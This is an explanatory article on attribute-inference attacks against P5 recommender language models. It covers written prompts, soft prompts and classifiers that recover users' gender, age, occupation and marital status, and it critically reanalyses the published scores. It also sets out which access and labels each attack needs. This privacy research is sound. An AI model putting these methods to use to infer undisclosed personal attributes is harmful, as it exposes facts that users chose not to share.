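# Recovering sensitive user attributes from language models by written prompts, soft prompts and trained classifiers

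## User attributes, language models and the measure of success

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person, such as gender, age, occupation or marital status, that the person may not want a computer system to infer or use. Recommender systems, which choose films or products to show each user, often work without receiving such facts and learn from what users watched or bought. Because this behaviour varies with age and gender, a system that learns it well may also learn those attributes. Attribute recovery is the attempt to extract sensitive attributes from the trained system.

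To recover sensitive user attributes from a recommender that is a language model, a researcher can ask it a written question, train a short sequence of vectors to place before its input (a soft prompt), or train a separate classifier on its internal vectors. Hua, Ge and colleagues (2024) tried all three on the same models in *UP5*. The written questions failed, and both trained methods had some success. How to interpret these results depends on where in a model the information sits and what the scores measure.

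### What a model stores and what it computes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The recommender that Hua and colleagues used, from *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), has a list of 32,128 tokens. The string "item_7391" is not on the list, so the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) splits it into four tokens, "item", "_", "73" and "91".

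The parameters of a model are the numbers that training sets. During training, the model receives an input text *x* and assigns a probability to each token of the correct output *y*. An optimisation program then adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make this quantity smaller:

−Σⱼ log P_θ(yⱼ | y₍<ⱼ₎, x)

Here yⱼ is the *j*-th token of the correct output and y₍<ⱼ₎ are the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model gives the correct tokens more probability. After training, the parameters stay the same for every input. The two recommenders that Geng and colleagues trained have about 61 million and 223 million parameters.

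Representations are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model computes for one input. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token in a table that is part of its parameters. The starting vector for "73" is the same wherever "73" occurs, apart from additions that mark its position and the word it belongs to. Layers of computation then mix information between the tokens, producing one vector per token that reflects the whole input. Swapping one film in the prompt for another can change every one of these vectors without changing the parameters.

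A classifier could score the same whether a language model stored information about a user during training or inferred it from the prompt. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts from the model's representations that user 23 is a woman. If the prompt listed the films she had watched, the model may have computed something close to her gender from general regularities about which films go together, without having stored anything about her. If the prompt contained only her user number, the model must have learned the link between that number and her habits during training, unless the numbering itself follows an order connected with gender.

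### How a language model becomes a recommender

Geng and colleagues named their method P5, for "Pretrain, Personalized Prompt, and Predict Paradigm". The method takes T5, an existing language model that turns one text into another, and trains it further on recommendation tasks written as text. Templates supply the wording, and a program fills in the user and item numbers from the data. The original P5 covered five families of tasks, including predicting star ratings and writing explanations, while Hua and colleagues trained their version on two.

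The first task, direct recommendation, gives the model a user number and no history. For user 23, the prompt reads "Which movie user_23 would like to watch among the following candidates?", followed by a list of film numbers. One candidate is a film the user chose and the others are drawn at random, so the model must rely almost entirely on the user number. The correct output is the number of the chosen film.

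For sequential recommendation, the prompt also lists what the user has watched. It might begin "User_23 has already watched the following movies 17, 1991, 29, 3039, 890" and then ask which film the user would like next. In both tasks, the model receives films only as numbers, without titles, genres or plot summaries, and each number tends to occur near certain others.

This design gives P5 no single vector per user, unlike many older recommenders. Matrix factorisation, for example, learns one vector for each user and one for each film, and recommends the films whose vectors best match the user's. A tester can look for gender in the user's vector. In P5 the user appears as several tokens ("user", "_", "23"), and the same pieces can turn up in the numbers of other users and of films. Their vectors also depend on the rest of the prompt, so user 23 has different representations in the two prompts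 above. A tester therefore has to decide which vectors to read, and from which prompts. Geng and colleagues decided against giving every user and item its own token because a large catalogue would add a huge number of tokens. They instead added a shared marker that ties together the pieces of one word.

### Two datasets, and labels the recommender never saw

Hua and colleagues ran their experiments on one dataset about films and one about insurance.

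| | MovieLens-1M | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | film ratings | insurance products held |
| Gender | 2 classes | 2 classes |
| Age | 7 classes | 5 classes |
| Occupation | 21 classes | 6 classes |
| Marital status | not recorded | 7 classes |

The *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) comes from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a film recommendation site. It holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000, each of whom rated at least 20 films. The users gave their gender, age band and occupation voluntarily, and GroupLens did not check the answers. Some of the labels are presumably wrong, which limits how accurate any method can appear. One of the 21 occupations is "other" or not specified, so the users in that class have no common trait to detect. The data are old, but GroupLens left demographic information out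 of its later set of ten million ratings, which is probably one reason fairness researchers still use this one.

The Insurance data come from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. Baselight's *Insurance Recommendation*, a copy of the Kaggle listing, suggests that they originated in Zindi's *Zimnat Insurance Recommendation Challenge* (2020). The Zimbabwean insurer Zimnat supplied records of nearly 40,000 customers for this contest. Each record shows which of 21 products a customer holds, along with details such as birth year and occupation.

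The insurance data gives a recommender far less behaviour to learn from than MovieLens does. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the same Kaggle set and dropped users with fewer than four recorded interactions. That left 1,231 users with 5,382 interactions, a little over four each, compared with about 166 for the average MovieLens user. The classes are also very uneven. Li and colleagues merged the rarer values of marital status and occupation until each attribute had three classes.

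None of these labels went into the recommender. Geng and colleagues designed P5 so that a prompt can describe a user by name, gender or age, but Hua and colleagues identified users only by number. They used the labels afterwards to train and grade the recovery methods. Any information about gender in the recommender therefore came from patterns of viewing or buying. Li and colleagues explain that attributes may influence what people choose, and a system that learns from many users' choices can capture that relation without anyone specifying it.

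### Privacy and counterfactual fairness

The privacy concern is that someone with access to the model could learn a fact that a user never disclosed. Trained recovery methods need labelled examples, so the realistic threat is a party that knows the attribute for some users and wants it for the rest, such as a service where only some members have filled in a profile.

The other worry concerns the recommendations themselves. Hua and colleagues give the example of an elderly user who wants to keep up with the films that younger people watch, and does not want age to steer the list. The standard they apply is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed for automated decisions in areas such as lending and hiring. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.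 Li and colleagues carried the definition over to recommenders. For every possible user, every recommendation list *L* and every other value *z′* that the attribute could take,

P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z)

*Z* is the sensitive attribute, *z* is its actual value for this user, and *X* is the set of the user's features that do not causally depend on *Z*. The left side is the probability of a list with the attribute at its actual value, and the right side is the probability of that list for the same user if the attribute alone had been set to *z′*, including any effects of that change.

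Those consequences make the definition demanding. A woman might have watched different films had she been a man, so her viewing history does not belong among the features that stay fixed. A classifier for college admissions can try to avoid inputs that depend on gender, but a recommender that learns only from histories cannot, and leaving gender out of its input does not make it fair in this sense. Li and colleagues therefore make the user's vector statistically independent of the attribute, so that nothing computed from that vector can depend on it. To test for fairness, they train a classifier to recover the attribute from the vectors, and count the system as fair if the classifier does no better than chance. Independence is sufficient for fairness but not necessary, because the rest of the model may ignore an attribute that the vector carries.

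Researchers disagree about how much the definition achieves. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that applying it requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world, such as whether the same person, born male, would have had the same friends and job. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition reduces to a much simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

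*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that sensitive attributes can correlate unfairly with ratings but can also shape people's real preferences. It proposes removing the first influence and keeping the second, but a classifier might still recover gender from a system that did this well. Some measures count the share of people whose result would change if their attribute changed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that these measures do not apply directly when demographic information is incomplete.

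### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can be misleading when groups differ in size. If 70 of 100 users are men, a method that always answers "man" is 70% accurate but has detected nothing. The score from always naming the most common group is called the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

F1 looks at one class at a time. Precision is the share of users placed in the class who belong there, recall is the share of the class that the method finds, and

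F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the method that always answers "man", recall for women is zero, and F1 is also zero by the usual convention. For men, precision is 70% and recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 82%. The average F1 over the two classes is 41%. A reader who sees only "F1 = 82%" would be misled, so it matters which class the score refers to and how the researchers averaged.

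Hua and colleagues report AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. Imagine five users and a method that gives each a score for how likely the user is to be a woman:

| User | Actual gender | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | woman | 0.8 |
| B | woman | 0.4 |
| C | man | 0.6 |
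| D | man | 0.3 |
| E | man | 0.2 |

Two women (A and B) and three men (C, D and E) make six pairs of one woman and one man. A scores higher than all three men, and B scores higher than D and E but not C. The method orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 83%.

If the method gives all five users the same score, every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 3/6, or exactly 50%. This is true whatever the group sizes, whereas always answering "man" would give an accuracy of 60% here. Random guessing also gives an average AUC of 50%, but in a finite sample the result is usually slightly above or below that. An AUC of exactly 50.00% is therefore a hint that a method may be giving the same answer for every user.

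A method that returns a word instead of a score still has an AUC. If it returns "woman" for A and "man" for everyone else, A ranks higher in three pairs and B ties in three. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 75%. With more than two classes, there are several ways to average. Li and colleagues compute an AUC for every pair of classes and take the unweighted mean, which keeps the largest classes from dominating the result.

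Their classifiers reached an AUC of 77% for gender, 84% for age and 60% for occupation, using the user vectors of an ordinary matrix factorisation model for MovieLens-1M, with no language model involved. After they trained filters to remove the attributes, the figures fell to between 53% and 60%, depending on the attribute and on which of two filtering methods they used. Chance alone can produce differences of a few points. If 604 test users (a tenth of MovieLens-1M) divide evenly into two classes, the AUC of uninformative scores has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. With 120 users it is about 5 points, and uneven classes make it larger.

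## How the three methods work

P5 consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the whole prompt and computes one vector for each token. The decoder then generates the answer token by token, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already generated. A written prompt changes the words that enter the encoder. A soft prompt adds trained vectors before the inputs to both the encoder and the decoder. A classifier takes the encoder's vectors as input and doesn't use the decoder.

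In an example by Hua and colleagues, user 10 has watched films 136, 798, 2778, 1894 and 1. Suppose someone wants to know this user's gender. The correct answer is "Male".

### Asking in words

The simplest prompt is just the question "What is the gender of user_10?" A second version adds a sentence before the question listing the five films, so P5 can use the films as well as the user number. Neither version includes a label for any other user.

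Hua and colleagues also tried in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from solved examples in its input without changes to its parameters. They randomly chose users whose gender they knew and placed a question and answer about each one before the question about user 10. The prompt begins "What is the gender of user_1? Female." and continues with user 2, user 3 and so on. In the version with histories, each example starts with the films that user watched.

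If the examples include five users' film histories alongside their genders, the model could, in principle, learn which films go with which answer. Without the histories, the examples show only the form of the answer and roughly how common each value is. Knowing that user 1 is a woman and user 2 is a man doesn't help the model infer user 10's gender, so any real information about him has to come from P5's parameters.

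Hua and colleagues added as many examples as the maximum input length allowed. Geng and colleagues set that limit at 512 tokens for the original P5. If the same limit applied, about 40 examples without histories would fit, since each takes roughly a dozen tokens. With five films per user, the number would drop to about 15. A full MovieLens history averages 166 films and would fill most or all of the space. The published examples list five films per user, and Hua and colleagues do not explain how they shortened longer histories.

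If unconstrained, P5 would probably answer with a film number, because that was the correct kind of answer throughout its training. Hua and colleagues prevented this with constrained generation. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to each of the 32,128 tokens, and a program discards every token that could not continue one of the allowed values. For gender, these are "female" and "male". If "male" has a probability of 0.0003 and "female" 0.0001, the output is "male", even though both probabilities are very low.

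A well-formed answer doesn't show that the model has understood the question. If P5 assigns a slightly higher probability to "male" whoever the user is, it will give that answer for everyone, and the AUC will be exactly 50%.

The allowed values also affect how hard the task is. Hua and colleagues give "above / below 55 years old" as example answers for age, which suggests two age groups, but their description of MovieLens lists seven. An AUC for two groups measures something different from an AUC averaged over seven groups, so the age scores may not be fully comparable across methods.

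### Training a soft prompt

A written prompt can only contain tokens from the model's vocabulary, and each token has a fixed starting vector. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) removed that restriction by using a soft prompt, which is a few extra vectors placed before the input. Training sets the numbers in these vectors while every parameter of the language model stays frozen. If the input has *n* tokens and each vector has *e* numbers, the model normally receives an *n* × *e* grid. A soft prompt of length *p* expands the grid to (*p* + *n*) × *e*, and the model processes it in the usual way.

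The added vectors need not match any word. Lester and colleagues looked up the words closest to their trained vectors and found clusters of related terms, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts did not read as sentences. A soft prompt trained to recover gender serves the same purpose as a written question about the user's gender, but a person could not read it.

A soft prompt of five vectors for a T5 model with 11 billion parameters has only 20,480 numbers to train. It can learn from a labelled dataset of any size, because the examples are used to adjust the prompt during training and do not all have to fit into the input at once.

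Li and Liang (2021) had developed a related method in *Prefix-Tuning* a few months earlier. They started from the observation that a suitable context can steer a model without changing its parameters. For example, a model is much more likely to produce "Obama" if the preceding word is "Barack". They add trained vectors at every layer as well as at the input, and in models with an encoder and a decoder, they add them to both.

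These vectors act through attention, the step in each layer that mixes information between tokens. For each token, the model compares the token's vector with a "key" at every position and takes in more of the "value" where the match is close. A prefix supplies extra keys and values that are the same for every input. Li and Liang found that training them directly was unstable and slightly reduced performance, so they trained a small neural network to produce them. After training, only the network's output is needed.

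Hua and colleagues cite Lester and colleagues for the general approach to soft prompts and Li and Liang for the networks that produce the vectors. A two-layer network produces the encoder's prompt, and a three-layer network produces the decoder's. They trained a separate pair of prompts for each attribute. For user 10, the encoder receives the soft prompt for gender followed by a plain statement of the films he has watched. The input contains no question and does not include the word "gender".

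Hua and colleagues do not specify whether the vectors enter only at the input or at every layer. They later train similar prompts to hide attributes, and report that one with five positions has about 92,000 parameters. In a 12-layer P5 with 768-dimensional vectors, five vectors at the input would have 3,840 parameters, while a key and a value for each position at every layer would have 5 × 12 × 2 × 768 = 92,160. The prompts for hiding attributes are therefore almost certainly prefixes of the kind Li and Liang proposed, and the prompts for recovering attributes probably are too.

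Training minimises this loss:

L = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₍<ⱼ₎, x, p)

This is the loss used to train P5, with the soft prompts *p* added. The input *x* is now the sentence about the user, and the correct output *y* is "Male" instead of a film number. Training adjusts *p* rather than the model's parameters θ.

If "Male" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.4, the loss for user 10 is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly raising each number in the two small networks would increase or reduce the loss, and moves each number a little in the direction that reduces it. After some steps, the probability might be 0.6 and the loss 0.51. The same networks are used for every user in the training set, so the adjustments that last are those that lower the loss across many users.

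To calculate how a change in the prompt affects P5's output, the program has to follow the change through the model's layers. It therefore needs all of P5's parameters, although it never alters them.

Hua and colleagues trained on 90% of the users and tested on the other 10%. For MovieLens, that is about 5,436 users for training and 604 for testing. If user 10 is in the test group, his label isn't used in training. The trained prompt goes in front of his sentence, P5 processes the whole input, and constrained generation picks between "female" and "male" as before.

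#### Why training a soft prompt can fail

Soft prompts work less well on small models. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts matched retraining the whole model only at around 11 billion parameters. Below that size, they did worse, and their success depended more on the prompt's length and starting values. Both of the original P5 models are far smaller. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) also lists slow convergence, sensitivity to the learning rate and a need for enough training data among the method's weaknesses.

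How well soft prompts work also depends on the text the model was trained on. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in damaged text. When Lester and colleagues applied soft prompts to this version, some mid-sized models never learned to output an allowed label. They copied parts of the input or returned nothing, and scored 0% on many tasks. After T5 was trained further on ordinary text, soft prompts worked reliably at every model size. P5was further trained to predict film numbers, which is also very different from answering in words.

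Constrained generation would hide a failure in training a soft prompt. A prompt that had learned nothing would still produce "female" or "male" every time, with an AUC close to 50%. A low score for a soft prompt can therefore mean either that P5 has no information about the attribute or that the training did not work.

#### Soft prompts that stand for the user

Soft prompts can also represent the user's traits directly. *Prompt Tuning as User Inherent Profile Inference Machine* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) starts a description in text, such as "This user's hobby is", and completes it with a trainable vector. Training adjusts the vector until a frozen language model assigns a high probability to the user's real history.

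This method needs no attribute labels, because the training target is the history itself. It produces vectors that describe particular users, whereas Hua and colleagues train one prompt for all users and get an answer in words. The drawback for attribute recovery is that the vector after "hobby" is trained only to make the history more likely, so it may not describe a hobby. Lu and colleagues use these vectors to improve recommendations.

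### Training a classifier on the user's vectors

The classifier leaves P5's input unchanged. The encoder processes a prompt about user 10, and the researcher takes the vectors it computes for "user", "_" and "10". These vectors reflect the rest of the prompt, including any films it mentions. Hua and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict the attribute from such vectors.

A network of this kind needs an input of fixed size, but different user numbers can split into different numbers of tokens. Averaging solves the problem:

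h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 3

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the vectors for user 10's three tokens. Hua and colleagues say they averaged the vectors this way for the classifier they later used to train P5 to hide attributes. They do not say so for the recovery experiment, but they probably did the same there.

The network turns h̄ into one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

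P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

The classifier produces two scores for gender and 21 for occupation on MovieLens. Its training loss is cross-entropy, −log P(c), where *c* is the user's actual class. Gradient descent changes only the classifier. Because the classifier comes after the encoder, unlike a soft prompt, training it doesn't require computing gradients through P5, and the encoder needs to run only once on each prompt.

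Hua and colleagues trained the classifier on vectors from all the input sentences in the training set, and a single user can appear in many sentences. If sentences about user 10 were in both the training and the test data, the classifier could score well by learning to recognise his number and repeat his label, without finding any general sign of gender. Dividing the data by user prevents this. Hua and colleagues describe such a division for soft prompts but not specifically for the classifier, though they probably used the same one for both.

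Li and colleagues had earlier used classifiers with seven layers on recommenders with one vector per user. During training, they randomly switched off 30% of the units to discourage the network from memorising examples. The two papers share authors, but Hua and colleagues do not mention taking the design from the earlier one.

#### Linear and multi-layer probes

A probe is a small model trained to detect a property from another model's vectors. Most probes in other language model research are much simpler than the classifiers described here. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect gender only if women's vectors tend to lie further than men's along some fixed direction. A network with several layers can also find patterns that depend on combinations of numbers.

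The difference shows up with just two numbers, *a* and *b*. Suppose that both are equally often positive and negative, and that they have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men:

| Gender | a | b | a + b | \|a + b\| − \|a − b\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| woman | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| man | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| man | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The sum *a* + *b* puts one woman above both men and the other below them, for an AUC of 50%. Changing the weights does not help, because the two women's scores are always negatives of each other, and so are the two men's. A linear probe would therefore do no better than chance on these vectors, although they determine gender completely. The expression in the last column separates the groups perfectly, and a network with a single hidden layer can calculate it.

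Extra layers also give the probe far more parameters to train. For vectors of 768 numbers and two classes, a linear probe has 1,538 parameters. A seven-layer network with hidden layers all 768 wide would have about 3.5 million, or roughly 650 for every labelled MovieLens user in the training group. Hua and colleagues do not give the widths of their layers, so the true figure may be quite different. A network that large can learn much of the task from the labels, so it is harder to tell how much its score reflects P5.

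A powerful classifier was a sensible choice for Hua and colleagues because they went on to train prompts that hide attributes from it. An attribute hidden only from a linear probe might still be available to a more capable classifier, and an attacker would have no reason to use only a linear probe. A linear probe makes more sense for studying how P5 itself arranges the information, because a successful one shows that a simple weighted sum is enough to read it.

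### A loss over two words or over 32,128

The classifier scored higher than the soft prompt on most attributes. Hua and colleagues suggest this is because a cross-entropy loss over a few classes suits the task better than a loss over the entire vocabulary.

The two losses are closely related. When the answer is a single token, the soft prompt's loss is also a cross-entropy, but with 32,128 classes, nearly all of which are irrelevant. If A is the set of allowed answers, here "male" and "female", the loss for a man splits into two parts:

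−log P(male) = −log P(male | A) − log P(A)

The first part is the loss a two-class classifier would have. The second part grows as the model assigns less total probability to the two allowed answers. If P5 gives "male" a probability of 0.03, "female" 0.01, and all other tokens 0.96 in total, and the correct answer is "male", the loss is 3.51. Of this, 0.29 comes from choosing between the genders and 3.22 from the probability assigned to other tokens.

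This gives the suggestion some support. Early training would mostly adjust the prompt so that P5 answers with a gender at all, which doesn't help it tell men from women. Constrained generation discards all other tokens at test time, so this part of the training doesn't improve the final score. The loss also includes a term for every token in a longer value such as "above 55 years old", even though only the first token distinguishes it from "below 55 years old".

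However, the disadvantage should shrink as training goes on. Producing one of the allowed words is the same task for every user, so a prompt could learn it fairly quickly. The remaining loss would then be essentially the two-class loss.

*P-Tuning v2* (2021) tested this more directly, with a similar result. It compared the two kinds of output for prompts inserted at every layer, keeping the other settings unchanged. In one version the model answered with a word such as "true" or "false", and in the other a small linear classifier chose the class. Performance did not differ significantly. These tests used ordinary English tasks, on models that had seen words like "true" and "false" in training. P5's further training used film numbers, so the choice of loss could matter more there.

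The experiment by Hua and colleagues cannot show whether the loss explains the gap between their two methods, because the methods differ in much more than the loss. The classifier reads the user's vectors directly and can change all of its own parameters. The soft prompt has to work through a frozen encoder and decoder, and any information about gender has to pass through the decoder before it can affect the answer. A cleaner comparison would keep the soft prompt and calculate its loss over the allowed values alone. If that closed the gap, the choice of loss would be a good explanation.

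### What each method requires

Customers of a recommender built on P5 may never be able to put a written question to the model. In the design of Geng and colleagues, a program fills in templates, so a customer might see only the recommendations. An outsider who could enter text would still need to know the number the service had given to the target, and the film numbers as well for the version with histories. Constrained generation also requires control over how the decoder chooses tokens. Someone without that control could ask for a one-word answer and discard any reply that was not an allowed value, which is a weaker form of the test.

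Soft prompts require the model's parameters and a way to insert vectors where words would normally go. The operator of the service has both, as does anyone with a full copy of the model. The classifier requires only the encoder's vectors for the user's tokens, so business partners could use it without the model if the service returned those vectors to them, either for each token or already averaged over the right ones.

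Geng and colleagues released their code, prompts and trained models for Amazon and Yelp data. They trained the models on four workstation graphics cards, so anyone with modest equipment can run all three methods on an open model like this. Labels for enough users are harder to obtain, and a user number in a released model is useful to an attacker only if they can match it to a person.

The methods use very different amounts of labelled data. A prompt with solved examples contains at most a few dozen labelled users, while a soft prompt on MovieLens learns from more than 5,000. This difference could explain part of any gap in their scores.

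| Method | Access to the model | Labelled users | What training changes | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Text in and out; control of the decoder to limit the answers | None | Nothing | The operator, or anyone who can enter text and knows the user's number |
| Question with solved examples | Same as for the direct question | As many as fit, perhaps 40 without histories | Nothing | The same people, if they know the attribute for some other users |
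| Soft prompt | All parameters, to calculate gradients; a way to insert vectors | 90% of users, about 5,436 on MovieLens | The two small networks that produce the prompts | The operator, or anyone with a copy of the model and enough labels |
| Classifier | The encoder's vectors for the user's tokens | Probably the same 90% | The seven-layer classifier | The operator, anyone with a copy, or a partner who receives the vectors, given enough labels |

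## What the three methods recovered from the same models

On the recommenders that Hua and colleagues built from T5, written prompts did no better than guessing, while soft prompts and classifiers both recovered some attributes. Hua and colleagues report these AUC scores, in percent:

| Dataset and attribute | Written prompt, no history | Written prompt, with history | Soft prompt | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
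| MovieLens, gender | 50.26 | 50.33 | 70.84 | 74.71 |
| MovieLens, age | 50.00 | 50.09 | 64.60 | 67.40 |
| MovieLens, occupation | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.50 | 53.47 |
| Insurance, gender | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.13 |
| Insurance, age | 50.00 | 50.33 | 51.80 | 56.92 |
| Insurance, occupation | 50.00 | 50.47 | 50.00 | 57.87 |
| Insurance, marital status | 50.00 | 50.20 | 70.28 | 76.37 |

The highest scores were for gender on MovieLens and marital status on Insurance. All three methods scored at chance for gender on Insurance. Insurance purchases may still contain some information about gender, since classifiers trained on several conventional recommenders predicted it better than chance.

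The classifier's 74.71% for gender means that it ranks a random woman above a random man about three times in four. It is less useful for identifying each user's gender than that figure suggests. Only 1,709 of the 6,040 MovieLens users are women, so always answering "man" is right 72% of the time. If the classifier's scores for women and for men follow bell curves of equal width, its best possible accuracy would be about 75%. The classifier would be much more useful for finding just some of the women. Under the same assumption, women would make up about two thirds of the 10% of users with the highest scores, compared with 28% of all users.

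### Why so many written prompts scored exactly 50.00

Eight of the 14 AUC scores for written prompts are exactly 50.00, which is what a method scores if it gives every user the same answer. Random guesses would not produce so many scores of exactly 50.00, because on a test group of 604 people they would typically score about two points above or below 50.

The other six scores lie between 50.09 and 50.47, which a few stray answers could produce. A test group of 604 MovieLens users would include about 171 women and 433 men. If P5 correctly answered "female" for one woman and "male" for everyone else, the AUC would be 50.29%. Hua and colleagues did not publish the individual answers, so nobody can check how often P5's answer varied between users.

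The 50.00s could also come from the way the scores were reported. None of the 28 scores in the table is below 50, although an uninformative method should score below 50 about half the time. Li and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with this one, describe AUC as running from 50% to 100%. It has that range only if the researcher reverses scores below 50% or raises them to 50%. If Hua and colleagues raised them, some of the 50.00s may originally have been slightly lower. The remaining six scores would still be closer to 50 than scores from random guesses on 604 users usually are, so near-constant answers seem the better explanation.

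It is also unclear which written prompts produced the scores, because Hua and colleagues describe four versions but report only two sets, one with histories and one without. The effect of adding solved examples is therefore unknown.

### How much could be chance

Hua and colleagues do not give margins of error, but a standard formula provides a rough estimate. For a method with no information about the attribute, the standard error of the AUC, or its typical distance from 50% due to chance, is

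SE = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test users in the two classes. With 171 women and 433 men,

SE = √(605 / (12 × 171 × 433)) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 percentage points. An uninformative method would land more than two standard errors from 50%, here about 5 points, roughly one time in 20.

The MovieLens gender scores easily pass this test. The soft prompt is about eight standard errors above chance and the classifier more than nine.

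The age results are less certain because the example answers in the written prompts divide users at 55. If the scores use that division, the test group would contain only about 38 older users, and the standard error would rise to 4.8 points. The soft prompt and the classifier would still score at least three standard errors above 50%. If the scores instead use all seven age groups, averaging across them would probably make the standard error smaller.

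Occupation has 21 classes, some of them tiny. Only 17 MovieLens users are farmers, so the test group would include one or two. If the average gives every occupation equal weight, its standard error is roughly 2 points. In that case, the soft prompt's 56.50% is probably a real signal, but the classifier's 53.47% is less than two standard errors above chance and could be luck.

For Insurance, the standard error depends on how many customers Hua and colleagues kept, which they do not state. If they removed customers with few purchases, as Li and colleagues did, about 123 would be left for testing and the standard error would be at least 5 points. If they kept nearly all of the 40,000 or so customers, it could be as low as 1 point. The marital status scores are well above chance in both cases. The classifier's scores for age and occupation, 56.92% and 57.87%, are convincing only if the test group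 was large.

These estimates account for the choice of test users but not for variation between training runs. A soft prompt trained from different starting values might score several points higher or lower, especially on a model as small as P5. Hua and colleagues report one score for each method and attribute, with no repeated runs.

### Whether the classifier beat the soft prompt

The classifier scored higher than the soft prompt on six of the seven attributes. The soft prompt was 3 points ahead on the other, occupation on MovieLens. Hua and colleagues conclude that the classifier is the more effective method.

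Most of these gaps are small compared with the sampling error. For gender on MovieLens, the classifier leads by 3.9 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 3.4 points. The actual standard error is probably somewhat lower, because both methods used the same kind of test group and may have used the same people. The lead could be real, but one test of this size cannot establish it. The same is true of the classifier's 2.8-point lead for age and its 3-point deficit for occupation.

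The classifier won six of the seven comparisons, which is weak evidence in its favor. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, it would win six or more about 6% of the time. One of the six wins, for gender on Insurance, was 50.13% against 50.00%, a meaningless difference.

The comparison may also be unfair to the soft prompt, depending on how Hua and colleagues calculated its AUC. A classifier ranks users by score, while a soft prompt makes P5 generate a word. The probability P5 assigns to that word could rank users similarly, but Hua and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

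If the soft prompt was scored only on its yes-or-no answers, its score understates how well it separates the groups. Under the bell-curve assumption, a method that scores 70.84% with yes-or-no answers would score at least 78% if users were ranked by its underlying probabilities. That is higher than the classifier's 74.71%, so scoring by probabilities could reverse the result for gender.

The Insurance gaps are larger, at 5 points for age, 8 for occupation and 6 for marital status. The soft prompt scored exactly 50.00% in two of the four Insurance tests, so its training may have failed. For occupation, the classifier's 57.87% suggests that the model's vectors may contain information that the soft prompt did not recover. That difference would matter to an attacker whatever its cause, but it does not show that soft prompts are worse in general, because a longer prompt or a different learning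 rate might have worked.

### Gaps in the reporting

The number of classes is uncertain for marital status as well as age. Hua and colleagues list seven marital categories in their description of the Insurance data, but their example answers are "single" and "married". If the soft prompt was tested on two classes and the classifier on seven, the 6-point gap compares different tasks. Either task could be easier. Using two classes gives the method more examples of each, but merging widowed or divorced customers into one of them could obscure differences in their purchases.

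The main results also mix the two trained methods. When Hua and colleagues compare P5 with other recommenders on MovieLens, they list 74.71% for gender and 67.40% for age, both from the classifier, and 56.50% for occupation, from the soft prompt. They seem to have taken the higher score for each attribute. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker with both methods could learn, but choosing the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate the result a little.

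In an earlier version of the paper, Hua and colleagues specify more clearly that they split the classifier's data 9:1 by user number, as they did for soft prompts. Memorised labels therefore cannot explain the classifier's score.

The P5 study reports no control tests. One control would train the same seven-layer network on shuffled labels, to see how much it could learn with no real pattern available. Another would predict gender directly from the list of films, without P5. Such a check can change what a high score means. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested two sets of published classifiers that read users' attributes from a chatbot's vectors, and found that simple counts of words and letter sequences outperformed one of the sets.

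### The same attributes in a larger model

Hua and colleagues also trained a recommender from OpenLlama-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters. By their count, the T5-based model has about 110 million. The table below compares the two, using the scores that Hua and colleagues list for sequential recommendation:

| Dataset and attribute | T5-based model | OpenLlama-3B |
|---|---|---|
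| MovieLens, gender | 74.71 | 73.39 |
| MovieLens, age | 67.40 | 59.59 |
| MovieLens, occupation | 56.50 | 50.43 |
| Insurance, gender | 50.13 | 51.32 |
| Insurance, age | 56.92 | 52.40 |
| Insurance, occupation | 57.87 | 50.97 |
| Insurance, marital status | 76.37 | 61.89 |

The OpenLlama scores probably came from the classifier, which Hua and colleagues chose as the opponent when training prompts to hide attributes, but they do not say which method they used. They give no separate scores for written prompts or soft prompts on this model, so all three methods can be compared only on the T5-based recommenders.

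The paper describes the OpenLlama results as largely consistent with those from T5. The attributes rank in the same order on MovieLens, and marital status is still the easiest to recover on Insurance. But the scores are quite different. Marital status is 14 points lower than with T5 and age on MovieLens is 8 points lower, while occupation is close to chance on both datasets.

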